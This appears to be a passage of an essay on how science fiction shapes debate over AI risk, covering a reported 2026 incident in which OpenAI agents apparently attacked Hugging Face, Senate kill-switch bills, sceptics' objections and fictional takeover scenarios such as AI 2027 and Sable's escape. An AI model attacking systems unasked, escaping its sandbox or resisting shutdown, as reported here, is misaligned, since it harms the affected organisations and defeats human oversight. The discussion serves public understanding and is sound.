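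The choice of film also affects which lesson people take from the incident. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, broadcast in September, the presenter Scott Detrow concluded from *The Terminator* that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. His colleague Geoff Brumfiel preferred *Ex Machina*, which ends with viewers realising that they never knew what the android was thinking. He said the messages between the Hugging Face agents had given him the same feeling. Nobody had told the agents to attack, he said, but they had a task and attacking was how they went about it. Brumfiel doubted that the world was heading for "The Terminator" just yet, and his comparison is closer to METR's findings.

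The AP article also shows how loosely people use the name "Skynet". When reporters revealed that the Israeli military was using Lavender, a system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, a Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The military says its analysts examine each target independently. Critics can reasonably ask how carefully they do so, but that question is about officers and procedures, and Skynet operates without any human officers.

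### Kill switches and faulty products

The incident had reached the Senate by 16 September, when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Fox News used the phrase "'Terminator' fears" in the headline of *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, published on the conservative site RedState, Lower (2026) reported that Republican leaders were calling the fearmongering about AI a political hoax.

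News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported more ordinary arguments. Kennedy worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves until people can no longer control them. He wanted companies, not the government, to be responsible for using the kill switch. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's objection blocked the bill because Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop.

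One would expect someone who pictures a rogue machine to propose a kill switch, but *Terminator 2* is an odd argument for one because Skynet starts its war when its operators try to shut it down. Researchers who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown would raise the same objection without the film.

The July attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. An off switch would have helped only if someone had known during the attack that there was something to switch off. This suggests putting at least as much effort into monitoring as into the switch.

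Two weeks later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", which could easily be a film title. The senators mostly discussed liability and disclosure. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what AI systems can do, how well the safeguards work and what goes wrong. He also said that agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI to watch other AI.

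The chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, compared AI to any other faulty product. He said that if agents crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, the people who made them should be responsible. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he complained about company executives who warn of the end of the world but won't accept any blame for it. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and his plan doesn't depend on the answer.

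Hawley's product comparison draws attention to the company that built the AI, which the Skynet story tends to hide. Viewers of the second *Terminator* film watch a machine make a decision, and few think afterward about its maker's liability. Calling the Hugging Face agents "Skynet" likewise blames the agents, whereas calling them a defective product blames OpenAI. But compensation is no remedy for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, so Hawley's approach suits the kind of harm that happened in July much better than the kind Kennedy was worried about.

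Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, took the worst case most seriously and relied on experts to argue for it. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had invited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, to brief senators on 16 September, the day Paul blocked Kennedy's bill. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

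Sanders said in his speech that he was no expert but listened to experts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He quoted Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and had said that he and his colleagues earnestly believe "AI could kill all humans". Sanders could quote someone who builds AI, whereas in 1983 Reagan had to describe the plot of a film to make the members of Congress in the room think about dangerous computers.

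## Science fiction as an objection to warnings and as a way of giving them

Critics of AI safety often dismiss warnings about AI as science fiction. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world was only science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He was arguing against slowing AI down, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently supported. Some of the people who worry most about AI have begun to write their warnings as stories, which makes the warnings easier to dismiss.

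### The objection at its strongest

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives a full version of the objection in *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022). He lists 16 gloomy films and series about AI and robots, several of which he loves. He thinks writers keep producing such plots because pessimism is more entertaining and sells better. If he is right, a machine takeover seems familiar because stories about it sell, and its familiarity is not evidence of what engineers are building.

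Thierer worries that the stories prepare the public for rules that treat every invention as "guilty until proven innocent", and that they distract people from more mundane problems such as making drones safer. His evidence for an effect on policy is thin. He says fear has already inspired such rules in the European Union, but the EU's draft AI law mostly concerned uses such as software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, which are not the subject of blockbuster films.

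He also claimed that the vast majority of experts saw no possibility of human-level AI any time soon, or perhaps ever, and quoted a few sceptics in support. The same summer, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers. In their combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059, so as a group they thought human-level AI was possible, though probably not soon.

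Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley call the reaction to AI a "technopanic" in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). They define the term as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. By that definition, a technopanic can be about a real danger.

The objection became much more prominent in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told Fox News that a "doomsday cult" had been predicting the end of humanity since before AI existed. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) added the comparison with fiction, which Sankar did not make in the remarks it quoted. Greenhut (2026), in *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, joked that the news made those "steeped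 in dystopian movies" want to build a bunker.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more careful in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but thinks the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

### What a resemblance to a film can show

Thierer is right that familiarity is no evidence of danger, and probability theory shows why. A piece of evidence should change someone's odds only as far as it is more likely in one case than in the other:

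new odds of danger = old odds × P(the films exist if the danger is real) / P(the films exist if it isn't)

Studios would have made films about killer robots whether or not AI was dangerous, because audiences like them. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and the films hardly change the odds.

But the same calculation shows that resemblance to a film is not evidence against a danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, then watches a lot of films and her estimate rises to 15 per cent. If she realises that the films caused the rise, she should return to 5 per cent, not zero. H. G. Wells wrote novels about atomic bombs and a time machine, and their appearance in novels did not show which would become real.

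CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* connects today's fears of extinction with the disaster films that followed the atomic bombs of 1945, such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*. This history is plausible, but it gives the sceptics little support because the films were about nuclear weapons, which CSIS itself describes as the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

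If origins in science fiction discredited the fear of extinction from AI, they would also discredit the hope of a golden age without want. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* traces Silicon Valley's faith in technology mainly to post-war science fiction, and treats the people who fear extinction as a sect of the same movement.

Some critics mention the film and then argue about something else. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that everyone knows the takeover scenario because it is a persistent trope, then invites readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible it sounds. But under the science fiction objection, people shouldn't rely on how plausible a story sounds. The article's examples support a better argument, that slowing AI down could also lead to deaths because AI might help to develop vaccines or deflect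 an asteroid.

### Refuting the film instead of the researcher

Amnon Eden, who ran a small London think tank called the Sapience Project, complained that critics of warnings about AI risk often attack the plots of films. Eden (2016) says in *The Singularity Controversy* that some critics have even attributed film plots to writers who had carefully rejected them. He gives only two examples, articles in the *Guardian* and Ars Technica, which are too few to show that the mistake is common.

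According to Eden, almost all serious writers on AI catastrophe reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry instead that AI could harm people through indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. Pointing out that computers don't feel hatred therefore rebuts the plot of *The Terminator* but not the argument about indifference.

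People who warn about AI are partly to blame for the confusion. Eden notes that philosophers and scientists, including Stephen Hawking, have used films to illustrate their points. He does the same, recommending "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice gives a broom orders he can't cancel, as a better guide than raging terminators.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, responds to film plots about machines becoming conscious. He asks readers to imagine a program that will, when run, form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program plans to beat its opponent. He argues that learning the program is also conscious wouldn't change anyone's prediction, so he thinks the danger depends on its competence.

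Russell also replies to the complaint that the danger is too remote to worry about, like overpopulation on Mars. In a passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote in *AI Risk Skepticism*, he says a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. This reply works against people who say it is too early to think about safety, but not against those who believe advanced AI will never be built.

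LeCun is partly in that second group, and the reasons he gave in Seoul did not involve films. He said that current AI, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, and that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet, and that an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear and rule humanity because AI improves gradually in many fields.

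The last of these is a good argument against an abrupt takeover, but it doesn't address a gradual loss of control. The comparison with jets depends heavily on safety standards, since people board jets partly because regulators can ground them. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is awkward for his argument, because a system that is good at software might speed up AI research itself. He also wants to build a new kind of AI that understands its surroundings and predicts what will happen next, and his reassurance about today's models might not apply to it. He has long argued that designers could build guardrails into such systems.

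Earlier that month, LeCun had told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed the summer's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI. A leak explains how OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it.

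Yann LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" because of their effect on teenagers, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). If he is right about the effect, people should be careful how they talk to teenagers, but it doesn't show that the fears are mistaken.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander have also had this argument without referring to films. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom and objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems better than others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, some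 later model will pass humans. This answers Pinker's first point better than his second, since even a brilliant system might have to wait months for the results of an experiment.

The science fiction objection is still partly right. If ten researchers who grew up on the same novels all find a takeover plausible, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be. Listeners should ask for the argument and check whether it still works without the story. The objection is also a fair criticism of how some warnings are worded. Lawfare reports that Amodei, who worries about AI catastrophe himself, has complained that some of the least sensible voices came to dominate the debate with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

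### Four warnings written as stories

The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a film of under eight minutes, in November 2017 and showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the film, a salesman on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive. He boasts that one bulk order could kill half a city. News reports then show unknown attackers using such drones to murder senators and student activists. At the end, Russell tells viewers that making these weapons would only require combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

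The film shows much more clearly than a legal paper could that a weapon that chooses its own targets needs no soldier for each target, so a small group could kill on the scale of an army. Its drones do exactly what somebody has told them to do rather than going rogue. But the film also had to make assumptions about the world around the weapon. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, objected in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that for the film's scenario to happen, governments would have to mass-produce these drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and develop no effective defence. Russell and three colleagues defended their assumptions in the same magazine.

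Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since supported both sides. Cheap drones have killed enormous numbers of people, but most of the drones have had human pilots, and armies have responded with jamming and nets. *Slaughterbots* drew millions of views, but view counts don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is closer to a forecast. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write a chronicle of an invented company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. Writing a chronicle forced them to show who sees the warning signs, what those people are afraid of losing and why they carry on, details they could have left out of an essay arguing that competition might lead people to trust unsafe systems. Readers can also compare the chronicle's dates with real events.

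The dates have a drawback. The title names the year the writers thought extremely capable AI was most likely to arrive, but some of them thought a later arrival was more probable. The story also gives no probability for either of its two endings, and a long chain of plausible steps can seem more likely than it is. The scenario drew wide attention and divided reactions. Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it. City Journal published a hostile article on the group behind it, claiming that progress was slowing and warning against "regulating AI as if science fiction were science fact". The claim about slowing progress has not held up well.

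Yudkowsky, who once warned against generalising from fictional evidence, put a story in the middle of his book with Soares. In it, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it, quietly gathers money and helpers, and releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't predicting these events. They compare themselves to someone who watches a beginner play against a chess program and can't foresee the moves but knows the program will win.

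The comparison makes their reasoning easy to follow, but it assumes that the world is like chess, where the stronger player can work out everything it needs from the board. Pinker disputes this assumption. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and shares much of their concern, complained in his review that the Sable story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. The survey of Soares's audience at Harvard doesn't show whether the story persuades people, because they heard an hour of argument and discussion.

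Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" on LessWrong in February 2025. He compares himself to a mechanic making the last checks on a spacecraft, whose job is to say what could go wrong rather than how beautiful the stars will look. His story shows well why a company's safety team might miss a misaligned model, since the staff have little time, ambiguous test results and a competitor close behind. Most LessWrong readers already knew the general argument, so the story's popularity there is weak evidence of how it would affect anyone else.

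Sable, the AIs of *AI 2027* and Clymer's model all use engineered diseases against humanity. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the stories' writers belong to one small community and read one another's work. A plot also needs a weapon, and a reader who finds the plague ridiculous may also reject the argument about training and competition. Published experiments on how any of these stories affects its audience are hard to find.

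### Making a slow failure vivid

All four stories build up to killing. A diffuse failure is harder to dramatise, but the *Black Mirror* episode "Nosedive" (2016) comes close to doing so. The characters rate each other after each encounter, and one of them, Lacie, ruins her life trying to raise her score. The score is a proxy objective for being liked, and it makes people false and anxious without anyone attacking them. In *Black Mirror and Narratives of Technological Malaise*, Hyland (2026) reads the series as a serious warning about ordinary wishes, such as the wish for approval, that technology magnifies until they do harm. Brooker has said he is just exaggerating something he has seen.

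"Nosedive" is vivid because it follows one person through a bad week. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a more personal version of this method, in which people write the story about themselves. They applied it to cuts in science funding and attacks on satellites, not to AI risk, but most people never notice either danger in daily life.

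A participant answers questions about her life. One AI agent uses the answers to write how the event might begin for her, a second predicts how it would affect her, and a third turns this into a plot. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while a fourth agent suggests a few words whenever she pauses. Participants accepted about one in six suggestions. They mostly supplied the feelings, and the physical detail came from the AI.

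In their first experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned 1,007 participants to three groups. One group of 333 wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Another 331 read an existing story about a new therapy that cured a girl's cancer, and 343 used the same writing tool as the first group to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same three groups (298, 303 and 293). Its personal story was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its existing story came from a NATO workshop.

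The table gives the effect of writing the personal story in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| What people rated | Compared with reading a story on the topic | Compared with writing about something irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| How close science funding felt | +0.36 | +0.80 |
| Support for science funding | +0.16 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| How close satellite attacks felt | +0.38 | +0.90 |
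| Support for satellite security | +0.54 | +0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64 per cent of those who read the ready-made one. The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments, but the effect on attitudes was substantial for satellites and close to zero for science funding.

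Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough estimate of the ready-made stories' effect. Compared with irrelevant writing, they made science funding feel closer by 0.44 standard deviations and satellites by 0.52, but changed support by only −0.06 and +0.13. Films and written scenarios about AI are ready-made stories too, so they might easily make a catastrophe feel close without changing what people want done about it.

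Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people's views on science funding were already settled. The topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, and political ideology explained more of the variation in opinion. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made one, but it had almost no effect among the rest. The researchers also replaced two questions about attitudes with seven in the second experiment, which may explain part of the gap between the topics. AI risk is now constantly in the news, which suggests that stories would have weak effects on attitudes towards it, but most people still know little about how such a disaster would happen.

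The participants' complaints would be useful to anyone writing about a gradual loss of control. Some found the 14-month wait, the detail that made the story concrete, too long to believe. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own troubles that they stopped thinking about policy. This complaint made up 13 per cent of the negative comments on science funding. A story about a gradual loss of control could easily have the same problem, because a reader may feel sorry for someone who loses her job without seeing why no company could afford to keep her.

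The participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, so the effects may fade. The experiments also tested the whole system at once, so they can't show whether the personal details, the opening scene or the act of writing made the difference. To measure closeness, the researchers asked how clearly people could imagine the event and how relevant it felt, not how likely it was. The method might therefore work just as well for an invented danger, and the researchers warn that a dishonest user could exploit it this way.

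### Stories to order

In their study of missing AI narratives, Chubb, Reed and Cowling took up one expert's suggestion that there is an AI "story crisis". The experts in the study thought the dominant stories were about either threats or technology that solves everything, and that technology companies, the media and science fiction writers told most of them. Chubb and her colleagues want realistic stories about everyday AI from a wider range of people, which they say means listening to existing stories as well as commissioning new ones.

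The historian Jill Lepore makes a similar point about the people who build AI. In an interview with Scientific American, she said technology leaders read Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, who wrote about rockets and robots, but not Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. On this view, there is plenty of good science fiction, and the problem is which books powerful people choose. The cultural historian Catherine Clarke told the same magazine that the new world would otherwise advance without any input from the humanities.

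Others have paid for new stories. The novelist Neal Stephenson helped start Project Hieroglyph, which published a collection of hopeful stories in 2014, and The Verge commissioned ten writers for a series called "Better Worlds" in 2018. Thierer, who would like such projects to succeed, admits they didn't attract much public attention. The Future of Life Institute offered up to $100,000 in prizes for a worldbuilding contest and announced the winners in 2022. Entrants had to describe the year 2045 in a world where AI had matched human abilities for at least five years, and to supply a timeline, short stories and answers to questions about how that world worked.

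The timeline was a good requirement because it made entrants explain how people got from the present to the happy ending. It also helps readers who struggle to picture a good future, since they can start by disagreeing with somebody else's.

A story written for a sponsor risks becoming propaganda. A technology company could pay for stories about charming robots, or a campaign group for stories about terrifying ones, and audiences may not find out who paid. The Future of Life Institute supports stories with different moods, but it wants policies on AI and chooses its projects with those policies in mind. Viewers who feel lectured may also turn against the message, as some of the Budapest students did with gloomy films.

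Naming the sponsor and letting writers reach a conclusion the sponsor dislikes would both help. The worldbuilding contest did not allow the second, because its rules required that the world of 2045 not be a dystopia. Nobody could win by arguing that the other rules made a dystopia likely.
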